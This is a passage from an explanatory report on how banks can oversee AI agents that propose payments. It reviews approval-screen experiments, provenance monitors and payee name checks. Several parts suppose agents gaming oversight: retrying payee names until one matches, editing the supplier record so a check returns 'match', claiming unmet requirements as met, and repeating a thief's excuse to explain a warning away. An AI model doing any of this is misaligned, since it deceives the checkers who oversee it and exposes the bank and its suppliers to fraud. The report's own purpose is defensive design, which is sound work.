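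OpenAI found that automated monitors detected misbehaviour substantially better when they could read the agent's longer working text than when they saw only its actions and final answers, although it reports that Astra's text reveals less than Sol's. Anthropic's automatic checker did better without the agent's text, but the two tests differ too much to compare. A bank can store the working text for monitors and investigators without showing it to the human checker, who would need time to read it and might be persuaded by it.

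An agent's stated reason is worth keeping after the decision, even if it is wrong. If a payment goes to a thief, investigators can compare the reason with the log and see whether the checker was shown a false statement. They can also search for the same sentence in other approvals, since an agent that wrote "confirmed with the supplier" after reading one email may have done so for other suppliers.

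## Experiments comparing approval screens for AI agents

A checker can test an agent's claims against the tool log, but someone has to decide how much of the log to show on the approval screen and how to arrange it. Three experiments published in 2026 compared ways of doing this. In one, people approved or denied an agent's next action, which is close to a bank checker's job. In the other two, people checked an agent's finished answer to a question, such as which apartment on a website is the cheapest.

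### Four screens for one request

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reviewed 15 agent systems and found that most ask the user to approve each command or call separately. The simplest offer only "allow" and "deny". A prompt like this can work when the request itself reveals the problem, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Hossain and colleagues call that a local violation. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

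Their invoice example is cumulative. The agent may send the auditor only summary totals. The user permits the tool and the recipient, but the attached file, report.csv, contains raw invoice rows.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 proposals, for 960 decisions in all. Half the proposals broke the user's restriction. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

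| Screen | What the reviewer saw | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | A brief account of the next action | The agent wants to send a report to the auditor |
| Exact arguments | The same, plus the actual tool, file and recipient | The sending tool, report.csv, the auditor |
| Full log | The same, plus the user's original instructions and every recorded event in time order | "Summary totals only", and a list of events, one of which records that the agent selected raw rows |
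| Consequence screen | The same facts as the full log, arranged around what the action would do | A statement above the buttons that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor |

Four design principles shaped the consequence screen. It restates the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It ties the review to the exact action, taking the tool, file and recipient from a recorder and not from the agent's description. It combines the pending action and the relevant history in one statement, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." To keep every claim checkable, it highlights the two events behind the statement and lets the reviewer open them.

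The statement did not label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves. The screen contained no fact or verdict missing from the full log, so any difference in results between the two screens should come from the arrangement of the information.

### Most of the gain came from the evidence

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Full log | Consequence screen |
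|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate approvals (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The unsafe approval rate fell by about 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Adding the exact arguments accounts for 11.7 of those points, adding the restriction and log for 10.8, and the new arrangement for 8.3. Nearly three quarters of the drop came from showing the evidence, and the rest came from rearranging it.

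The experiment cannot separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the log, because the third screen added both. A reviewer who reads "summary totals only" beside a request to send a file may grow suspicious without reading the log. The distinction matters because the restriction takes up one line and the log may take up fifty. A bank could test a screen that quotes the customer's order and leaves out the log.

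The benefit of the consequence screen is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the trials, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference given the data and the model, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Each person judged six bad proposals, so two or three unusually careless people in the log group could have produced the raw gap of ten approvals.

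The evidence for a time saving is slightly stronger. Reviewers decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, and the interval, 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, just excludes zero. The consequence screen still took twice as long as the short description, a difference of about 28 minutes a day for a checker with 100 proposals.

Legitimate approvals fell by seven in 120 between the first and last screens. At the raw rates, if one payment in 100 is wrong, a bank that moved from the short description to the consequence screen would hold up about 19 good payments for each extra bad one it stopped. The same calculation gave 66 for the two-sided arguments in Si's experiment. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people were different, but it suggests that showing evidence holds up fewer good payments per bad one stopped than showing two opposing generated arguments.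 At the Irish fraud rate of 1 in 10,000, the consequence screen would hold up about 1,900 good payments for each extra bad one stopped, which is hard to justify for ordinary payments.

Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost one bad proposal in four. They approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 with the log, and 7 of 40 local violations, compared with 10 with the log. In the longest workflows, where reading a log takes the most effort, they approved 13 of 60 bad proposals, compared with 20 with the log. For violations involving a dependency that ran through several steps, however, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a chain of files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

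### How the monitor traces a file

A statement such as "built from raw invoice rows" needs a reliable source. In the design of Hossain and colleagues, it comes from a monitor that records the calls the agent makes, with their inputs and effects, and never reads the agent's account of them. The monitor keeps a map of which item came from which. Its links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". Whenever the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies this rule:

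origins of the new file ⊇ origins of input 1 ∪ origins of input 2 ∪ …

The new file inherits at least the origins of all its inputs, even those the agent copied nothing from. In the invoice example, report.csv inherits the raw rows as an origin, and the pending send would pass them to the auditor. This rule keeps the monitor from losing track of sensitive data when the agent renames or converts a file.

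However, a proper file of totals is also derived from the raw rows, because the agent had to read them to add them up. If the monitor blocked every file derived from raw rows, the user would never get the summary. The monitor therefore compares the restriction with how the agent derived the file, which requires a more detailed record.

Before a consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts. It returns "unknown" if its record of how the item came about is incomplete, "violation" if the record is complete and the combined effect breaks the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. A system with only two verdicts would have to count missing evidence either as safe, which hides the gap, or as a violation, which creates a false alarm.

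The supplier payment has a similar chain, from the email to the supplier's record to the queued payment. A monitor that traced the account number back could tell the checker that the agent took it from an email, which the diff of the payment does not show. If the supplier system did not report changes to the monitor, the checker would see the verdict "unknown", meaning that the monitor could not trace the account number.

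Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers, at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction and 120 where it was not. It detected 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" for two. When the researchers removed the links between files, it detected 48 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. When they removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for checking actions against the user's instructions.

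Of the monitor's 112 alerts, 95.5% were right, but half of the test cases were violations, a far higher share than in the earlier example of 10,000 payments with 20 wrong ones. In that example, the same error rates would produce about 18 correct alerts, 416 false ones and 166 "unknown" verdicts on good payments, so only about 4% of the alerts would be right. If a bank turned the verdict into a risk flag, it would crowd the checker's screen much as the 5% false-alarm rate did. The bank could instead show the consequence as a plain fact on the screen, as the experiment did, without interrupting the checker with an alert.

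The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Researchers tested this in simulated runs with two small open models, and some runs contained misleading content meant to steer the agent. Blocking both violations and unknowns reduced unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when the researchers hid part of the record from the monitor, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed. Many banks run old systems that would leave similar gaps. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them silently.

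### What the volunteers did not face

The consequence statements in the user study were always correct. In practice, a monitor would miss some violations, and the reviewer would read a statement that made a bad action look harmless. If the monitor missed 7 of 120 violations, as it did in its own test, and reviewers approved all seven, the unsafe approval rate with the consequence screen would rise from 24.2% to about 28.6%. The screen would lose more than half its advantage over the log. Nobody has measured how reviewers respond to a wrong statement on this screen, and Hossain and colleagues call that a necessary next study.

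The participants were unpaid, had no money or reputation at stake, and reviewed no bank transactions, although the purchasing tasks come fairly close. Half the proposals were bad, so participants expected trouble. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. They did not register it in advance, so they could have chosen among several ways of adjusting the figures after seeing the results. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the order of the four screens. That order is what one would expect if people decide better with more relevant facts. A trained checker would probably start from an unsafe approval rate below 55% and might gain less from each improvement to the screen.

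### Evidence pages for checking an agent's answer

Zhang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, studied people who check an agent's work after it has finished. In their example, an agent has to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a listings website. It sets the student filter and the price order correctly but searches in Highland Park, a different city. The apartment name it returns looks just as plausible as a correct answer would. A link to the listings page wouldn't help the checker much, because the page would open without the agent's search and filters.

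Their software, HANSEL, gives a language model the question, the agent's answer and the record of its work. The model selects the web pages that contributed to the answer and the relevant words on each. HANSEL then reopens those pages as the agent left them, with the search terms and filters in place, and highlights the words. The pages are live, so the user can, for example, change "Highland Park" to "Detroit" and look at the new results. If the agent answered from general knowledge and visited no relevant page, HANSEL has no evidence page to display, and the user can see that evidence is missing.

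The researchers compared the model's choice of pages with their own on 96 tasks. HANSEL cut 497 visited pages to 227. Of the pages it selected, 80% were relevant, and it found 86% of all the relevant pages. Annotators also judged 532 highlighted passages and accepted 84% of them. In some of the others, the model had presented its own reasoning as text from the page. A user who looks for such a passage won't find it, and so can notice the mistake.

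Fourteen people, mostly from technical and business fields at a university, then checked eight answers each, four of which were wrong. Participants alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary chat screen with links to sources, and both screens included the agent's full list of steps. They had five minutes per task, could use a web browser, and had to submit the correct answer, not just a verdict on the agent's.

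| | Ordinary screen | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, on a seven-point scale | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Participants corrected 19 of the 28 wrong answers they saw with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the ordinary screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

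The recordings help explain the faster times. With the ordinary screen, participants often repeated the agent's work in a separate browser, and one copied its sorting and filtering steps. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correct submissions without leaving the program. Reopening a page in the right state removes this repeated work. A bank could open the supplier's last paid invoice at the account number in the same way.

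The rise in confidence is harder to interpret. Confidence rose by 1.2 points, while accuracy rose by at most seven percentage points. Some participants used the evidence pages to begin their own check. Others mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without asking whether those actions were right. Participants also knew that a researcher was watching and had asked them for correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

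### Faster error-finding and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the same combination of speed and confidence, and their data give more detail on when the confidence was false. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses websites and displays its steps as a long list of text and screenshots.

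The first study looked at how people used the existing list. In one task, the agent needed ticket prices for an aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This was the most common mistake, and only three participants noticed it. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, said this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

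In the second study, participants tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions.

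People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps from the plan "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart may have done worst because it is the summary that makes the process most prominent. A bank would have the same problem if it showed checkers a tidy sequence such as "invoice received, order matched, account verified, payment prepared". A good clerk would take each of these steps, but the sequence doesn't show how the agent verified the account.

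Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, and said the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary list of steps with a new screen they had built around the specification. The new screen marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if nobody could confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement opened the step and the highlighted part of the screenshot that the mark was based on. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each screen, and half of the answers were wrong.

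| | Ordinary list of steps | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when the participant found an error | 270.8 s | 229.6 s |
| Time, all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People who found an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new screen, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The researchers report no meaningful improvement in accuracy. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, an unsafe approval rate of 46%. They also imply that the four-point gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected with the ordinary list but accepted with the new screen.

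Participants who accepted a wrong answer were much more confident in it with the new screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the row of ticks raised their confidence. They prepared the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A bank could make the same mistake by letting an agent fill in the checklist for its own payment. A checker who sees a tick next to "bank details confirmed" may not open the evidence behind it.

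A confident error does more harm in a bank than a hesitant one, because a checker who has doubts can hold the payment and call the supplier. If a screen removes the checker's doubt but not the error, the checker has no reason to call. Participants in the study didn't have this option and had to choose yes or no even when they doubted an answer.

### What the three experiments measured

| | Hossain and colleagues | Zhang and Nam | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study |
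|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or deny the next action | Check a finished answer and correct it | Judge whether a finished answer is right |
| Participants | 80, each with one screen | 14, each with both screens | 12, each with both screens |
| Comparison | Consequence screen against the same facts in time order | Evidence pages against source links | Checklist linked to evidence against the list of steps |
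| Who prepared the guidance | The researchers, always correctly | A language model, with some errors | The researchers, repeating the agent's errors |
| Failures when the agent was wrong | 32.5% → 24.2% | 39.3% → 32.1% | 46% → 46% |
| Time | 38.6 s → 33.2 s | 167.7 s → 130.4 s | 232.9 s → 221.3 s |
| Confidence | Closer match with accuracy | Rose | Rose, most of all after accepting a wrong answer |

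The failure rates in the table measure slightly different things. In the HANSEL study, a participant could reject the agent's wrong answer and still submit another wrong one, so the share who accepted the agent's error may be lower than the table suggests. Checking was faster in all three experiments, but none found a fall in missed errors large enough to rule out chance. The evidence that better organised information saves checkers time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them catch more bad proposals.

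The results on confidence look contradictory, partly because the researchers measured different things. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether the decision was right. A lower score is better, and the score fell from 0.164 with the log to 0.143 with the consequence screen. The other two studies recorded how confident people felt. Confidence can rise while the Brier score improves if people become surer mainly of their correct decisions.

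The accuracy of the guidance may also explain the difference. The consequence statements that participants relied on in Hossain's experiment were true, while the green ticks they relied on in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sometimes reflected the agent's own mistakes. If this explanation is right, the source of a summary matters at least as much as its layout, and a bank should base the summary on recorded events. No experiment has varied source and layout separately.

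In the studies where people checked finished answers, they could use a browser, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have narrowed the gap between their two screens. Bank checkers rarely have time to rebuild a payment from the original order, so the screen may influence them more, for better or worse. They also decide before the action takes effect, as Hossain's volunteers did, while someone checking a finished apartment search loses little by finding an error a day later.

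### Linking each claim to its source

All three designs rely on links that a person can follow from a claim to its evidence. Researchers prepared these links by hand for some of the experiments. A bank could not do that for every payment, so software would have to make and test them.

The simplest test is to look for the same figure in the source material, but this catches few errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Matching the number alone accepted almost every claim that had a genuine source, but it also accepted 87% to 95% of the claims whose source was wrong or missing, because the same number often occurs somewhere else. When the test also considered the context around the number, the share of accepted claims that had a genuine source rose from 77% to 92%, but the test accepted only 60% of all the claims that had a genuine source.

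*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a method in which an agent must submit each claim with a type and a locator, which gives the exact place where the evidence should be. For the claim that a savings goal is $20,000, the locator is the goal's field in the stored budget. Software retrieves the value stored there and compares it with the claimed value. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model is given only the claim and the cited content, without the agent's surrounding argument. If the software cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason. In the paper's example, the software rejects an agent's claim to have emailed a report because the cited source does not exist.

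The checker should also see rejected claims. In *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts results from clinical trial papers into tables, a separate verifier reads each value on its cited page. If its reading does not match, the value still enters the table but is labeled "uncorroborated" and sent to a person for review. The designers note that a number can be on the right page but answer a different question. An invoice, for instance, may list the net amount a few lines from the amount with tax.

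The amount of evidence behind each link also matters. In a small user study, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared a minimal set of source sentences, passages returned by a search, and no source. Participants judged that the minimal set contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, far more often than they did for the search results. One complained that the search results did not explain the answer. When the source was missing or poor, people often searched the document for keywords. Long extracts were hard to interpret even when every sentence was necessary, and one participant asked for highlights that matched each part of the answer to its sentence.

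An exact link does not make a source independent, though. If the agent cited the supplier's record for the new account number, which the agent had entered there itself, the software would find the number and accept the claim.

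## Payee name checks: a fact the checker gets from another source

The bank that runs the supplier's supposed new account can confirm whose it is, because it keeps the holder's name. Until recently, EU law did not require anyone to ask. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), a bank had carried out a transfer correctly if the money reached the account number on the order, whatever name the order gave. A thief could therefore pair a real supplier's name with his own account number, and the payer would see a familiar name on the screen.

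Banks in the UK and the euro area now check the payee's name before the payer approves. The UK's largest banking groups introduced Confirmation of Payee in 2020 after their regulator ordered them to. More than 320 organisations now offer it and complete over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The euro area's version, Verification of Payee, became mandatory on 9 October 2025. About a year later, 2,724 of the 2,806 payment providers on its register answered these checks, according to The Paypers' *Verification of Payee readiness by country* (2026).

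### How the check works

The EU regulation sets out the steps:

1. The payer gives its bank the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, before it lets the payer authorise the transfer.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with the account holder's name in its own records.
4. The payee's bank sends back its answer.
5. The payer's bank displays the answer. If the names differ, it must warn that the money may go to an account that the named payee does not hold.
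6. The payer decides whether to go ahead. The check itself may not prevent the payment.

The table shows the four possible results for an order that names an invented supplier, "Norden Pumps".

| Result | What the payer sees | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The names agree | Someone of that name holds the account |
| Close match | The holder's real name, "Norden Pumps GmbH" | The names differ slightly, and the payer can judge whether that matters |
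| No match | A warning, without the holder's name | The payee's bank has a different name on record |
| Not possible | A notice that nobody could check | Nothing about the account |

PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) gives punctuation, word order and endings such as "GmbH" as examples of differences that produce a close match. The last result can come from a timeout or an account that does not exist, according to The Payments Association, a British industry body. A checker should treat that result as a check that still has to be done, like the "unknown" verdict of the monitor that records an agent's steps.

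In the supplier example, a name check on the thief's account ending 9020 would probably return "no match". The checker would get this result from a bank that has never dealt with the agent, so it would be the same even if the invoice, email, diff and rationale all looked perfect.

### Effects on mistakes and on fraud

The check has reduced mistakes. *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (Payment Systems Regulator, 2022) reports that the value of payments accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year of checks by the six largest British banking groups. The figure covers errors that a name check can catch, such as a wrong digit in the account number. Such errors made up about a quarter of all misdirected payments in late 2020, according to a footnote in the regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021). Other changes may have contributed to the fall, but it began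 in the quarter when the first banks switched the check on.

The effect on fraud is smaller and less certain. The regulator looked at authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the payer into sending the money. It counted only the kinds that a name check might stop, including invoice fraud and false orders from a company's chief executive. It then compared providers that had the check with providers that did not:

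| Change since the third quarter of 2020, up to | Value of these scams | Number of these scams |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The number of scams fell more than their value in every period with a measurable effect. By the third quarter of 2021, the average scam was about 38% larger relative to the comparison group (0.90 ÷ 0.65). The check may therefore have stopped mostly small scams, which is discouraging for a bank worried about payments as large as EUR 184,500.

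Even the early falls may overstate the check's effect. Suppose providers with and without the check each receive 100 scam payments, and thieves then move ten from the first group to the second. The counts become 90 and 110, a relative fall of 18%, although victims have lost the same amount of money. The Payment Systems Regulator saw signs of such movement. Providers without the check handled less than 5% of the value of payments on Faster Payments, the UK's real-time system, but received 15% to 20% of the value of these scams. The regulator also used this to argue for making about 400 more providers join, so that thieves would have fewer places to go. It estimated that the extension would prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud a year and cost the providers about £20 million.

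Nearly complete coverage may work better. One supplier of the service told the regulator that fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by more than three quarters in another European country where almost every bank took part. The supplier had a commercial interest, and the regulator thought the figure might overstate what the UK could expect. Later British figures don't settle the question. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* found that losses from these scams fell by about 21% after October 2024, but it evaluated a new duty to reimburse victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures, not the name check.

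The euro area's check is too new for a comparable estimate. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million checks in the first five months, according to its *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That is about a third of Latvians, far more than thieves could have been targeting, so most of them were probably thinking of mistakes rather than fraud.

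### When a genuine payee fails the check

In Luxembourg, 60% of the first checks returned a match, 19% a close match, 14% no match and 7% no answer, according to *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* by ABBL, the country's banking association. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports similar results in France, with a match or close match in 80% of 180 million checks after one month, and little change in the number of transfers.

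With fraud at around one payment in 10,000, nearly all of Luxembourg's "no match" results must have involved honest payees. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists several causes. Companies trade under names that differ from the one on the account, some systems cut long names short, and the check may read only the main account when a firm collects money for others through sub-accounts. Banks also have no common method of comparing names. Fewer names may be cut short if a proposal in the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) is adopted, which would lengthen the name field in payment messages from 70 characters to 140.

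In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 payments are wrong. At Luxembourg's rate, about 1,400 of the 10,000 would return "no match", and at most 20 of those payments, or 1.4%, would be wrong.

A "no match" result is much more likely to indicate fraud when the payee's account has just changed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 of the payments go to new account numbers, 10 of them supplied by thieves. If the name check returns "no match" for 14% of the 190 honest changes and for 9 of the 10 dishonest ones, the checker gets about 36 warnings, a quarter of which are for fraud. The UK service already works roughly this way, checking a payee's name only when the payer adds the payee or changes the account details.

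A bank can also compare the result with the supplier's previous one. If the old account ending 4471 returned a match under the same name, a difference between the trading name and the legal name can't explain why the new account ending 9020 doesn't. If the old account never matched either, the new "no match" gives the checker very little information. For companies, the EU regulation also allows a bank to let the payer identify the payee by a tax number or a legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies. The payee's bank then compares that number if it has it on file, which avoids mismatches caused by nicknames or shortened names.

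### Warnings that payers ignored

Some victims saw the check's warning that the name was wrong and still paid the thief. The Payment Systems Regulator found a "significant number" of such scams in the data from the six banking groups. Thieves had learned to prepare victims for the warning, often by saying that the bank had opened a "safe" account to protect their money and that the account was too new to return a match. The victim then saved the thief as a payee and got no warning on later payments. The regulator also suspected click fatigue, since customers had to get through several screens.

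Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked firms in its consultation response (*The Payment Systems Regulator's consultation on CP21/6 Confirmation of Payee Phase 2*) to test their warnings and to consider phoning customers who had received a negative result, or delaying their payments. In the EU, payers who go ahead after a warning may lose their right to a refund, so they also have a financial reason to take warnings seriously.

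Criminals were directly manipulating most of these payers. A bank's checker usually isn't dealing with the criminal and has a duty to be suspicious, so checkers may well ignore a smaller share of warnings. But an agent that repeats a thief's statements without their source could explain the warning away. If the email about the new account claims that "our bank has not yet updated the company name", the agent may give that in its rationale as the reason for the "no match".

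If the name check runs when the agent changes the supplier's record rather than when it queues the payment, the agent receives the warning and the checker may never see it. A bank should therefore store the result where the agent cannot edit it and show it to the checker with the first payment to the new account.

The rule that the check may not stop a payment protects customers from their banks. A bank paying its own suppliers can still set a stricter rule for its staff, such as requiring a call to the supplier before anyone approves a first payment to an account with a "no match" result.

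### Frauds that return a match

A match proves that the account belongs to someone with the stated name, but not that the payment is right. The Payment Systems Regulator describes thieves who had victims pay into mule accounts, whose holders let criminals use them, and cited the match as proof that the payment was genuine. The thief only had to give the victim the account holder's real name. A thief who registers a company with a name close to the supplier's might get a close match or even a full one.

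About half of British losses to authorised push payment fraud in 2021 came from scams that a payee name check was unlikely to prevent, such as fake investments, where the victim pays the person he means to pay. The check is also unlikely to catch an employee who sends in invoices from a company he secretly owns. The account, name and invoice all match, so only someone who asks what the bank received for its money would find the fraud.

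Some payments never go through the check. In 2021, UK banks could not run it in 10% to 15% of cases, although later rules brought in many more providers. In the EU, businesses that submit many payments together can opt out of the check for the whole package. This matters for supplier payments, which companies often send in bulk. If an agent combines 300 invoices into one file, the packet could contain no name checks and look much like one in which the checks found no problems.

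The agent can also get a match by changing the name it submits. After a "no match" for "Norden Pumps", it could try the name in the email's signature, or a name revealed by a close match, until the payee's bank confirmed one. The checker would then see "match" beside a name that is not the supplier's, and might not read the name. Retrying can also be legitimate, as when a person corrects a misspelt name. In a related case, where an outside payment service fills in the payee's details for the payer, the EU regulation makes that service responsible for ensuring that the details are correct. A bank can do better by taking the name from the supplier's signed contract, having its own software send the query, and showing the checker every earlier attempt.

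### An approval that is valid for one payment

A name check gives little protection if someone can change the account number after the checker approves the payment. To guard against this when customers pay electronically, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The UK has its own version in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

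The regulation specifies what the code must do and leaves the calculation to the banks. A common method uses a secret key that the payer's device shares with the bank:

1. The payment system fixes the amount and the payee and sends them to the payer's device.
2. The device displays them, and the payer approves, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The device calculates the code: code = f(key, amount, payee).
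4. Just before it pays, the bank repeats the calculation with the amount and payee in the instruction it is about to execute.
5. If the two codes are equal, the bank pays. If they differ, it refuses. It accepts each code only once.

Suppose a checker approves a payment to the supplier's old account and someone then changes the account. The toy calculation below adds the amount to the last four digits of the account number, multiplies the sum by a secret key of 3,817, and uses the last four digits of the result as the code.

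| | Payment that the checker approved | Payment after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 184,500 | 184,500 |
| Last four digits of the account | 4471 | 9020 |
| Sum | 188,971 | 193,520 |
| Sum × 3,817 | 721,302,307 | 738,665,840 |
| Code | 2307 | 5840 |

The bank has the code 2307 but calculates 5840 for the altered payment, so it refuses to execute it. A thief could get around this simplified version by lowering the amount by exactly as much as the account digits rose. Real cryptographic functions mix the fields so thoroughly that, without the key, the thief can only guess. With a six-digit code, each guess has a one in a million chance of being right, and the regulation allows no more than five failed attempts in a row before the bank blocks the payer.

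The code protects the payer only if the screen displays the same fields that went into the calculation, so the EU rule also requires banks to protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the approvers' screens did not show them what they were signing. If the payer uses a multipurpose device such as a phone, the bank must limit the damage that a compromised device could do, for instance by running the approval in a separate secure part of it. For a bank that uses agents, this means no agent should be able to operate the computer on which the checker approves its proposals.

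The rule is weaker for batches, where the code has to cover only the total amount and the specified payees. If a batch pays EUR 184,500 to one supplier and EUR 500 to another, somebody could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. To prevent this, a bank has to calculate the code from every line of the batch.

Dynamic linking protects customers who authorise payments, and supervisors can exempt dedicated corporate payment systems that are at least as secure. A bank would have to choose to apply it to its own checkers, but it works for any exact action. For a credit limit, the code could cover the customer, the old limit, the new limit and the end date. For a fraud rule, it could cover the full text, so that changing one threshold would void the approval. For a payment, it could also cover the version number of the supplier's record, so that a later edit to the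 record would send the payment back to the checker.

The code guarantees that the bank executes what the checker approved, even if that was the thief's payment to 9020, so the bank still needs the name check.

### Other independent views

An independent data view needs a source that the agent cannot edit, a query that the approval software sends itself, and a filter (the name, account or dates that determine which records come back) that the agent does not control. One test for all three is whether the agent could have changed what the checker sees by typing something different.

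| Data view | Source | How the agent could spoil it | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee name | The payee's bank | Change the name on the supplier's record to the thief's, so that name and account agree | Take the name from the signed contract |
| Ledger balance | The ledger | Pick a date or account with a healthy balance | Read the paying account's balance at the time of approval |
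| Customer master file | The file and its history of changes | Edit the record before proposing the action | Show the last version that a person confirmed, and every change since |
| Sanctions result | The screening service | Submit a shortened or misspelt name | Submit the full legal name and show the date of the result |
| Call-back record | The phone system's log | Supply the number from the thief's email | Show the number dialled and the document it came from |

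An agent that can edit the master file can also defeat the name check. Suppose it reads a thief's email and changes both the payee's name and account number in the file. The approval software then reads the new details from the file and sends them to the payee's bank, which correctly answers "match". That answer is worthless as evidence that the right payee will be paid, even though the agent had no part in any step after its edit. The file's change history would reveal the edit, provided the agent cannot write to that history.

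The 2024 regulation tells banks to screen their own customers at least once a day against the sanctions lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen, and not to repeat that screening during each instant euro transfer. When banks screened every transfer, the large majority of flags were false, and banks had no time to investigate them in the seconds an instant payment takes. A checker who approves such a payment should therefore see "the payee's bank screens its customers daily", because a green tick would suggest that someone had screened this payee for this payment.

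The name check and the call-back can also fail together. If both the name and the phone number come from the supplier's record, a single edit to that record makes both checks unreliable. The checker would see a matching name and a completed call, but both would rely on details from the same email.

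## Approval steps that financial firms and supervisors have described

Few financial firms have published how a person approves an AI agent's proposals. One account is in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft issued for comment in June. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its practices are not binding. The draft includes short case studies from unnamed firms, which reported their own results.

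### An agent that proposes fraud rules

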